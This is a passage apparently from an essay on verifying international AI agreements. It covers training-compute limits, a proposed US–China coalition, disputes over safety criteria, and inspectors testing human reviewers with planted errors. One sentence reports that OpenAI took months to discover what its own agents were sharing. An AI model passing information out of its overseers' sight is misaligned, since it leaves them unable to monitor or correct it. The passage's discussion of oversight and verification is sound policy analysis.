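The methods are also meant to protect confidential information. This would ease Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a state could prove that it was complying without revealing as much about its systems. But Baker and colleagues warned that many of the technologies did not exist yet or had not been tested under realistic conditions. Verifying large training runs therefore looks possible in principle, which weakens the view that AI is too hard to monitor, although governments could not yet rely on such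 verification.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, designed an agreement around such methods. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is key to the plan because the two sides don't trust each other. The research limits would probably be harder to check than the training limits, since a few people can work out a better method on a small number of computers. The agreement would preserve access to current, safe AI applications, so companies could go on replacing managers with the systems they already had.

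Amodei suggests blocking models that become more capable without a matching improvement in safety and security. Lifland would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research, which inspectors could measure fairly objectively. Under Amodei's rule, inspectors would have to judge whether safety had kept up, and Lifland doubts that the science of risk assessment is good enough to avoid disputes about this.

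Limits on delegation are harder still to verify. Monitoring devices might show that a company is running a particular model, but the model could do much the same computation whether it was advising a manager or replacing one. Inspectors would have to find out who can reject the system's decisions, how often they do, and how long they spend on each. The company itself may not know. OpenAI took months to discover what its own agents were sharing, so it could have unknowingly given an inspector a false report.

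An inspector who can work inside a company has better options. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have much the same access as employees, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every leading developer. These evaluators could insert deliberate mistakes into an AI system's output and count how many the human reviewers caught. Airport security agencies test their staff similarly, by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans. A reviewer who approved everything in two seconds would soon fail. A government could require this test of companies within its borders, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to let each other's inspectors run it in a missile command center.
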